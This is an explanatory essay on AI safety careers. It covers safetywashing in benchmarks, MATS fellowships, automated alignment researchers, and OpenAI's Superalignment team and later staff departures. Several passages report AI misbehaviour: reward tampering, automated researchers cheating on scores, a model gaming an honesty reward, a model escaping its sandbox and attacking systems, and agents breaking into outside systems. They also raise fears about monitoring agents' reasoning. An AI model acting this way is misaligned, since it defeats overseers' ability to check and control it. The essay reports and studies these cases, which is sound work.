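where *D*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. Take five invented models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability. If they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety benchmark, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the benchmark mostly follows capability. If they rank 4, 5, 2, 3, 1, the squares add up to 36 and ρ is −0.8, so the more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues write these figures as percentages.

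| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
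| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measure capability. Whether a benchmark does so can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the topic. In chat models, two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 and 20.1 per cent.

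A worried researcher needs to know whether work on a given kind of safety makes models more capable, but a high correlation shows only that more capable models get better safety scores. RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's results on several standard tests, including HellaSwag, one of the 12 in Ren's capability score. A researcher who had checked InstructGPT against such tests in 2022 could have concluded that the method did nothing for capability. But critics worried that RLHF made existing abilities much easier to use and sell, which the tests would not have measured.

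Newer studies confirm that many safety benchmarks are hard to interpret. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model, so a company can appear to reduce bias by improving its model's reasoning.

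Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that on one test for AI agents, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 real models. They also found that models with more general knowledge were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, likewise mentions preliminary evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. But Wang and colleagues rightly call their analysis exploratory. An apparent trade-off between two of their benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models) disappeared when they had 18. Ren's figures come from only 26 models, some of them closely related, so the smaller differences in the table may also disappear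 with more data.

### The safety researcher's dilemma

A safety result that also improves performance may bring the systems the researcher fears closer, but it appeals to people who don't share those fears. Reviewers can see the gain in a familiar table, engineers can use it, and a company can pay for more such work out of its revenue. A result that only prevents harm has none of these advantages with readers who doubt the harm, so it will probably be harder to publish and fund. The evidence for that difficulty is indirect, since Birhane and colleagues studied papers that had already succeeded.

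Money set aside for safety makes the dilemma less severe, but it also gives researchers a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, along with companies' public relations and the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research. A funder who wants to prevent harm therefore has to judge the work itself rather than rely on its label. Christiano, whose field Ren and colleagues criticise, likewise writes that work on RLHF is not automatically good and needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

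Scalable oversight is closely related to capability. It aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't check unaided, for instance by having a second system point out mistakes in a long program. Researchers often test it on GPQA and QuALITY, and scores on both closely track capability. Ren and colleagues complain that the term has increasingly come to mean giving models feedback on their reasoning steps to make them better at mathematics. A careful researcher could keep the model fixed and measure how many more planted errors a person catches with help. But Ren and colleagues report that norms like this tend to erode. Early work on whether vision models cope with damaged images used measures that controlled for capability, and later work drifted away from them.

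Even a researcher who measured only the errors people catch would face the dilemma, because developers can use better human judgements to train better models, as they did with RLHF. Scalable oversight may be worth the risk, because people will need some way to supervise systems that outperform them, but it is a poor choice for someone whose main aim is to avoid speeding up AI development. Bengio's Scientist AI has the same problem.

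Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, is much less tied to capability. More capable models in Ren's sample were no better at resisting them, and if anything slightly worse, so progress requires work aimed at the problem itself. The field has rewarded similar work before. Yang and colleagues credit two early papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network, with establishing a subfield. The papers won attention by showing that respected systems failed, and didn't have to improve average performance.

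Jailbreak resistance still has commercial value. A bank is more likely to buy a chatbot that strangers can't manipulate, and a company may be more willing to release a stronger model if its safeguards hold. The work may therefore encourage investment despite its low correlation in Ren's table. But it leaves the model's general abilities roughly unchanged, while better oversight can raise them. For a researcher like Ines, jailbreak resistance offers a reasonable chance of recognition with less risk of contributing to the harm she fears.

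### Demonstrating dangerous behaviour

The early papers on adversarial examples gained attention by showing a failure. Safety researchers can do the same with more serious behaviour by showing, in a controlled test, that a system deceives its users or resists correction. Such results are new and quantitative, and they give people who find abstract arguments unconvincing something to examine. The research Christiano would most like to see includes small, controlled examples of the problems he fears.

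ChatGPT shows how persuasive a working system can be. Nobody designed it as a warning, but it moved Yoshua Bengio towards safety work when arguments alone had not. Critics of RLHF count ChatGPT as the method's main harm, and Bengio's change of direction is a benefit to weigh against that. It doesn't settle whether RLHF did more good than harm, because ChatGPT also persuaded investors and competitors, who wanted something different from AI, to spend more on capabilities.

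A demonstration of danger makes a narrower point, but others can also learn from it what is possible. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that the most convincing demonstrations require real advances in capability. The commenter imagines Alice, who trains an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its own reward, and then finds a way to stop it. Bob is unconvinced and says that a more competent system would learn how its surroundings work without doing anything that looks suspicious, and could use that knowledge later. Alice would seem to need a more competent agent to answer Bob, and building one is capabilities research.

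The objection is strong against researchers who build new agents to frighten people. It is much weaker against those who test models that companies have already released, as Wang and colleagues did with their scenarios of blackmail and leaks, because the abilities exist whether or not anyone measures them. Publication can still help someone misuse a model, but researchers can reduce that risk by telling the developer first and by reporting how often a failure occurs without explaining how to cause it. Withholding the method makes it harder for other scientists to check the result, which matters when sceptics suspect the test was contrived.

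Ines's planned thesis chapter would be a demonstration of this kind. If she finds that her cheap training method makes models worse at refusing dangerous requests, she will have warned the people who use it, in the literature they read. Her supervisor would probably then suggest fixing the problem. A fix would make the paper stronger and the models safer, but it would also remove one of the best reasons for a company not to use cheaper training.

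## MATS and other training programmes for entering safety research

A researcher who wants to move into safety research full-time usually needs training and an income while they learn. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a non-profit that provides both. It pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for ten to twelve weeks of funded research, mostly in Berkeley or London, and now runs three cohorts a year. MATS reported 631 alumni in its call for the winter 2027 cohort.

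### From application to paper

The autumn 2026 cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December. MATS pays these fellows $5,000 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives them $8,000 a month for computing. The next cohort starts in January 2027 and lasts twelve weeks. Its fellows receive $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in all.

MATS is hard to get into. According to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026, when MATS planned its largest cohort up to then, and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Automated scoring then cut the number to 804, and these applicants chose the mentors they wanted to work with. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and the 63 who did not get offers went on a waiting list.

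About three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems. MATS scored them as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Before adding up an applicant's marks, MATS multiplied the research mark by 1 if their experience directly matched the research they were applying to do, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Someone who earned 80 on every part would therefore total 80 with direct experience, 74 with adjacent experience and 64 with distant experience. This means people who change direction face something like a pivot penalty before they have written anything on the new subject.

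Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly. They traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end. In the group that Anthropic staff supervise, researchers pitch projects at the start and fellows spend about a week trying some out before they choose. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, these projects usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, often finished after the programme with further funding. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, so the whole path can take over a year. Extensions currently pay $7,680 a month, and MATS accepts roughly 80 per cent of the fellows who apply for one.

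In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 68 of 106 respondents had published something since the programme, and 35 had a paper at a leading conference. These totals are the sum of the figures MATS reports for each cohort. The rates were lowest for the most recent cohorts, who had had little time to publish.

### What MATS can take credit for

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, it gave 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. The lower figure may mean that recent graduates are finding it harder to get jobs, or just that they haven't had long to look. In the same call MATS put its alumni at just over 450, three quarters of which is about 340 people. That is a lot of safety researchers for one programme to have trained, but few compared with the 19,874 AI researchers AI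 Impacts invited to its survey. The size of the whole safety workforce depends on whom one counts, for instance whether it includes engineers who train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests.

Alumni have joined Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and founded organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. How many work at each type of organisation is less clear. A table in the analysis of the 2025 survey puts 83 to 100 per cent of each cohort at safety organisations and 50 to 100 per cent at frontier companies. Both ranges can be right only if many jobs are counted in both categories, and the accompanying text gives a different range for safety organisations, 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS also takes people from all backgrounds, so the 75 per cent figure doesn't show how many gave up capabilities research to join.

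It also doesn't show how much difference the programme made. Most people who apply presumably want to work on safety already, and MATS picks the ones who look strongest. If 60 per cent of participants (an invented figure) would have found safety jobs without the programme, it changed the careers of only 15 per cent, or about 70 of 450 people.

In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. But a better CV or reference mainly helps one candidate beat another to the same job. It adds to the field's output only if employers would otherwise have hired someone worse or left the post empty. Founding an organisation is better evidence that the programme adds to the field, because it creates jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research,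 says in a MATS announcement that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't have happened without the programme. These are all alumni's own judgements, and the survey probably attracted the successful ones. MATS (2026) advises readers to treat the survey's results as an upper bound.

A better test would follow the 63 people on the waiting list. Mentors thought them good enough to rank, so those who never got a place should resemble the weaker admitted fellows fairly closely. If a much smaller share of them than of those fellows were doing safety research two years later, MATS could reasonably take credit for the difference.

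The selection process seems noisy enough for reapplying to work. In three earlier cohorts, application materials explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission but had almost no relation to those ratings. These relationships are weak partly because only admitted fellows receive ratings, and they are all fairly strong. Still, rejection is weak evidence about an applicant's ability. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer applicants had applied before.

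The replaceability argument also applies here, because selection is noisy. Whoever accepts a place takes it from someone on the waiting list who might have done nearly as well, so the new fellow adds less safety work than it seems. When a capabilities researcher switches, their old team also loses them. If they are hard to replace there, that loss may matter more than anything they do as a fellow.

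### Routes for established researchers

A stipend of $6,400 a month suits a student better than someone with a mortgage. In 2026 MATS launched a separate Residency for experienced people, which it describes in *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The Residency takes up to 30 people a year, pays them $155,000 to $285,000 a year and provides computing as needed. Residents can get up to $25,000 for relocation, and those from abroad can get help with a visa. They choose one of three tracks, which MATS describes in *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*.

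| Track | Who it suits | Length | What the application asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Experienced people entering safety, including capabilities researchers | 6 to 24 months | A research plan, and how earlier work prepares them |
| Anchor | Researchers who want a staff post to pursue their own programme | 1 to 2 years | Proof of independent work, and referees who supervised or evaluated it |
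| Incubation | Founders of a new line of research or an organisation | 6 to 24 months | A 90-day plan, with the evidence that would make them stop |

MATS accepts applications for early 2027 from 25 August to 31 October 2026, and its next application window opens in March 2027, according to its *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*. Applicants don't need a doctorate or a background in safety.

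Of these programmes, Bridge comes closest to the line of retreat that the LessWrong commenter wanted. Established academics can use it for a sabbatical of up to two years to redirect their research. They could keep their university posts, as Yoshua Bengio did, but unlike him they wouldn't have to raise millions of dollars for their own organisation. Residents also get help finding a job afterwards.

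People who lack only money or computing power should consider a grant instead, according to MATS's guide to choosing a track. A career transition grant typically pays someone to study or do independent research for some months. The recipient has more freedom than a resident but usually has to find their own mentor and arrange their own visa.

One alternative to MATS that accepts doctoral students is ERA:AI's ten-week funded fellowship, which runs in Cambridge, England, from 18 January to 26 March 2027. It offers its top fellows at least six more months of funding. Applications closed on 13 September.

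### An engineer and a doctoral student

Marek, another invented example, is 43 and works for a company that trains large AI models. He earns $350,000 a year, manages eight people and has never published a paper. If he did the twelve-week fellowship and a six-month extension, he would receive about $65,000, plus housing and meals for the first twelve weeks. His present job would pay about $256,000 over the same period. A Bridge place at $220,000 a year would pay about $161,000, which would cut his loss from roughly $190,000 to $95,000. In either case he might also have to give up unvested shares.

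His lack of publications is less of a problem than he might expect, because the Residency accepts other work samples and referees can vouch for work that an employer keeps confidential. If his visa depends on his employer, he should have an offer and a new visa before he resigns. There are at most 30 places a year across all three tracks, so he shouldn't count on getting one.

Next year Ines will be in the fourth year of her doctorate, with about six months of funding left. A fellowship on the winter 2027 terms would pay her $19,200 with no rent, which might let her keep sending money home. But her visa makes taking part difficult. MATS can arrange a J1, a US visa for exchange visitors, but fellows who need one can't attend part-time in Berkeley, and MATS provides no visa support for London. She would probably have to take leave from her doctorate, and could then lose the right to stay in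 the country where she studies. MATS allows remote and part-time participation only case by case, so she would have to find a mentor willing to agree to it.

The better plan is probably to finish the chapter on refusals, submit her thesis and then start a fellowship. The chapter might turn her adjacent experience into direct experience, which was worth six points in the earlier scoring example. A fellowship extension would then give her time to publish, much like a short postdoc. Applying takes a few hours, plus three to five more if she reaches the coding test, so it is worth doing even with about a one-in-eighteen chance of acceptance. But she can't let her right to stay in the country depend on being accepted, so she should also apply for ordinary research jobs.

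### Mentors, jobs and outsiders

MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Most mentors also have their own research to do, so the number of fellows can't grow much faster than the number of experienced people willing to supervise them. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the field's most obvious opportunity is to recruit "amplifiers", his term for people who are good at managing others. He drew the idea from a survey of 31 leaders and hiring managers at safety organisations. If Kidd is right, Marek's experience of running a team may be more useful to the field than published papers would have been.

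Jobs are scarce too. MATS's announcement of the Residency lists alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" among the people Bridge is for. Evidently, some people who got through the competitive selection and finished the training are still waiting for the job they wanted. Unless funders pay for more posts, training more people will mostly increase the number waiting. LawZero hopes to add roughly 60 posts by mid-2027, but even if MATS alumni filled them all, that would employ only about half of one summer cohort.

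Outsiders sometimes complain that safety research is a closed circle, and the admissions data give this complaint some support. A reference from a safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. Yet it was only modestly related to mentors' later ratings, and most of that relation disappeared once the analysis accounted for other features of the application. Mentors have good reason to trust the word of people they know, but a letter from Ines's supervisor, an expert on training costs, would probably count for less than a weaker letter from someone in the field.

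The closed circle matters even more to someone who hopes to change what AI researchers consider important. After a year at MATS, a former capabilities researcher will have mentors, friends and collaborators who mostly agree with them already. The colleagues who might have learned something from arguing with them over lunch are still at the old laboratory, which is what worried Hirschman about critics leaving. Papers can still reach those colleagues, and MATS counts more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, though the total doesn't show how many come from capabilities researchers.

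Another objection is that these programmes train people who then go into capabilities work. But 75 per cent of pre-2026 alumni work in safety, so even if all the rest worked on capabilities, there would be three safety researchers for each capabilities researcher. Some of the rest are surely studying or doing something unrelated. The programme would do more harm than good only if one capabilities researcher did over three times as much harm as a safety researcher did good.

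Some critics would accept a ratio like that, since capabilities researchers have far more money and computing power behind them. Defenders answer that safety is the smaller field, so an extra person makes more difference there. The calculation also leaves out what people would have done without MATS, which isn't responsible for an engineer joining a capabilities team if they were going to do so anyway. But some of the 75 per cent may be working on methods like RLHF that make AI more useful, or lending respectability to a company whose direction their safety work can't change.

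### Competing with automated researchers

Anyone who spends a year retraining assumes that the new skills will still be scarce afterwards. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this for one kind of safety research. The study used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to run automated researchers that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the score and tried again.

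Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The researchers combined the benchmark results by taking their geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would have an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. The researchers disqualified any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, however safe it made the model.

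For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours. They averaged 2.5 years in technical safety research, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours, so they were more experienced than most people who have just finished a training programme. Each had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues then implemented their ideas. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven behaviours, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

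Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the humans could not test their ideas and improve them. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best of them. Anthropic also sells the model it was testing, which is a reason to want other groups to repeat the study.

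The automated researchers' cost advantage is harder to dismiss. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor it trains on, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five automated researchers running for 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. In both sets, however, the automated researchers had read the published literature, and they relied on it heavily. In their work on flattery, 98 per cent of their methods used variants of one known technique. This is good evidence that they can refine existing ideas, and much weaker evidence that they could start a new line of research.

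In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten behaviours, and Sonnet had been working to raise that score. Even so, companies may soon need fewer people for routine safety training, one of the jobs newcomers might have hoped to get.

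Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, automated researchers look for methods, and people refine what they find. Someone retraining now would do better not to specialise in fixes for problems that already have good benchmarks. The field has more need of people who can design tests for failures that are rare or appear only after days of work, or who can tell when an automated researcher is wrong. In this study, 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The monitoring caught these, but a future system might hide its cheating better. The MATS Residency already lists keeping AI-assisted research checkable among its priorities, and someone like Marek, who has spent years reviewing other people's code, may be well prepared for that work.

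Newcomers have a harder problem, because they usually learn research through small, well-defined projects, which are what automated researchers do best. A fellow could still learn by building the test and checking the machine's answers. Chen worked on the study as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, the company's counterpart to MATS, and designed the contest, which was the human part of the job. The work on Ines's chapter divides similarly. To find out whether cheap training weakens a model's refusals, she has to decide what to test and why it matters. Once she has a reliable test, an automated researcher might need only a weekend to find the fix her supervisor wants.

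## OpenAI's Superalignment team and safety work inside AI companies

Someone who already works at a frontier company may not need a programme like MATS, because the company probably has a safety team they could join. Marek, the invented engineer, could keep his salary and shares, and nobody would ask him for publications. But his employer would still decide how much computing power his new team received, whether to act on its findings and whether to publish them. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised computing power to a new safety team in advance, but the team lasted ten months.

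### A promise of computing power

OpenAI announced the team, Superalignment, on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment and one of the developers of RLHF. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explained that RLHF depends on people being able to judge what an AI system does, and that people won't reliably be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems.

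The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To check this automated researcher, they would use software to search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the network. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave and test whether their methods detected it.

OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem ("compute" means computing power). It urged people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment to switch to it. This gave capabilities researchers at OpenAI a very good way to change direction, since the work used the same skills and the same employer would pay for it.

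OpenAI's promise to give the team 20 per cent of its computing power left the timing unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that nobody told the team how to spread the 20 per cent over the four years. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027 (invented figures), it would owe the team 20 units in all, only 2 per cent of the 2027 total.

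In December 2023 the team published a paper testing whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with a superhuman one. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Many of these answers were wrong, but GPT-4 did not simply copy the mistakes. With a training adjustment that reinforced its own confident answers, it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its supervisor.

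### The team breaks up

Six people who knew the team's work told Kahn anonymously that the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests for extra processors between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A few days before Kahn's article appeared, Leike had said in public that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, which supports the sources' main point, though he gave no figures.

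The team also lost its most powerful advocate, Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse afterwards, while one said it had existed from the start. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it processors. The promise had no timetable and no one to enforce it, so the team had to rely on Sutskever's influence.

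In spring 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, a former member, for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what information they were accused of leaking.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May. On 17 May Leike explained why on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). According to Editor & Publisher, he had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place for this research, but had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

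Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model. Kahn describes their approach as putting much more effort into testing models in development than into theories about how to make future ones safe. Many safety researchers would defend that choice, but OpenAI had promised to fund different work.

### Where its members went

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to continue the same line of research. John Schulman, who took over OpenAI's work on the risks of more powerful models, also moved to Anthropic that August. The following February he joined a start-up that Murati had founded. Aschenbrenner set up an investment fund specialising in AI.

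Leike's move to Anthropic let the research continue. Anthropic's 2026 study of automated researchers produced a modest version of the system the Superalignment team wanted to build. The move also gave a competitor of OpenAI one of the best-known people in the field, which matters to anyone who thinks competition between the companies is part of the danger.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within about three months, more than thirty times what LawZero started with, and he no longer has to ask another company's managers for processors. But the founders said at the launch that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so Sutskever had started another company trying to build the most capable systems. Anthropic began in a similar way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI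 Development* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and presented their company as the more responsible one.

Marek could transfer within his company or look for a safety job at a competitor, but very few people could raise a billion dollars. An internal transfer would take the least effort, but it would also be the easiest for his employer to reverse.

### Computing power, release and publication

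Executives at OpenAI decided how many processors Superalignment received. At Anthropic in 2026, a security team had much more authority over other people's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an effort that the team began in early April because the company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers. The team directed the whole company to strengthen its defences, putting this ahead of other work, including research, where necessary.

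Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic described the reassignment only on 31 August, in a post about its response to incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, but the reassignment was not part of that response. The company gave up a good deal of product work for a few months, but most of the effort went into protecting its own systems and data rather than research on how to give AI systems safe goals. Anthropic admits that it also missed the weakness behind the incidents, which was poor monitoring of tests that outside organisations ran.

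Safety staff usually have less power over releases than over training. At OpenAI, a group of employees reviews dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. During training, staff can sometimes act on problems they notice. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model had begun gaming its rewards. The model wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer and added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

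In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and staff flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks as faulty. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use for longer.

Companies also control what their researchers tell outsiders. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, before leaving OpenAI, accused it in an internal message of discouraging research critical of AI's effects. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company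 let METR's investigators work in its offices for six days.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. Korbak says he was told only that it was because of how he communicated with METR, but he believes it was because he warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes his account and Balesni's denial that he leaked the company's intellectual property. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a note in which OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

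Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. Even if OpenAI's account is right, a safety researcher whose job includes talking to outside evaluators can lose that job by saying more than the company allows.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, whose public warning about human extinction drew more than 100 million views, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself, and says he is leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

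Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives the impression that he spent three years there. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would do so as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what a well-informed researcher feared, but he was not reporting misconduct.

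The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon had left, while Hubinger spoke out and stayed in his job, and the two actions together were probably harder to dismiss than either alone.

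*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following week, partly fuelled by company chiefs calling for a slowdown. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators check whether his company kept its safety commitments.

Anthropic was already heading toward Amodei's promise before Coxon resigned. On 31 August it wrote that the world would benefit if the industry agreed on a verifiable way to slow down, and that it would soon explain how it meant to help. Coxon may still have made the company move faster or promise more.

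Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time but waited three months to explain why. He had joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that staff who trust Anthropic more than its competitors will find it easier to justify compromising on safety to keep it at the frontier. They also have a reason to think badly of those competitors, because if OpenAI can be trusted, there is less need for Anthropic to race it. He says he did not see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he left.

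Zarkesh credits the company with bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, but he still thinks it has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. His former colleagues can check and dispute these specific claims. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, gave them less to check or dispute in the letter he wrote when he left in February 2026. He described constant pressure to set aside what matters most but, as Landymore complains, included almost no specifics.

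### Do safety jobs at frontier companies do more harm than good?

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argues that such research does more harm than good on average. One reason it gives is that methods for inspecting and aligning a model can also help engineers build more useful ones, as happened with RLHF. Research on dangerous abilities may also give others ideas for creating them. Superalignment's experiment with GPT-4 raises the same worry, because a company would want strong performance from cheap, unreliable training answers even if it didn't care about superintelligence.

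Defenders reply that researchers can do some necessary work only inside these companies. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to independent alignment research, it said that some work needs access to the most capable models and a great deal of computing power. Anthropic supplied an example in August 2026. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that models could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because they had neither the model nor the tasks. This defence doesn't apply to projects that would run equally well on a freely available model.

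Ellen also objects that safety research helps companies sell products. It does, but this gives companies a commercial reason to pay for safety, and a customer who insists on a reliable model may lead a company to delay an unreliable one. This incentive is strongest for failures that customers notice. Nobody was buying protection from superintelligence in 2023, which may help explain why Superalignment struggled to compete with product teams for processors.

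A visible safety team can also give its company credibility, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians. For this reason, Ellen asked 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation, to stop listing jobs at frontier companies. 80,000 Hours removed two of the listings he had complained about, but defended the rest and said that even some jobs outside safety could be the best career step for its readers.

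Safety researchers can also take that credibility away. Leike's resignation embarrassed OpenAI because the company had presented his team as essential. Hubinger's public doubts carried weight because he runs the work he was doubting. But researchers have to be willing to speak, and in 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements put former employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

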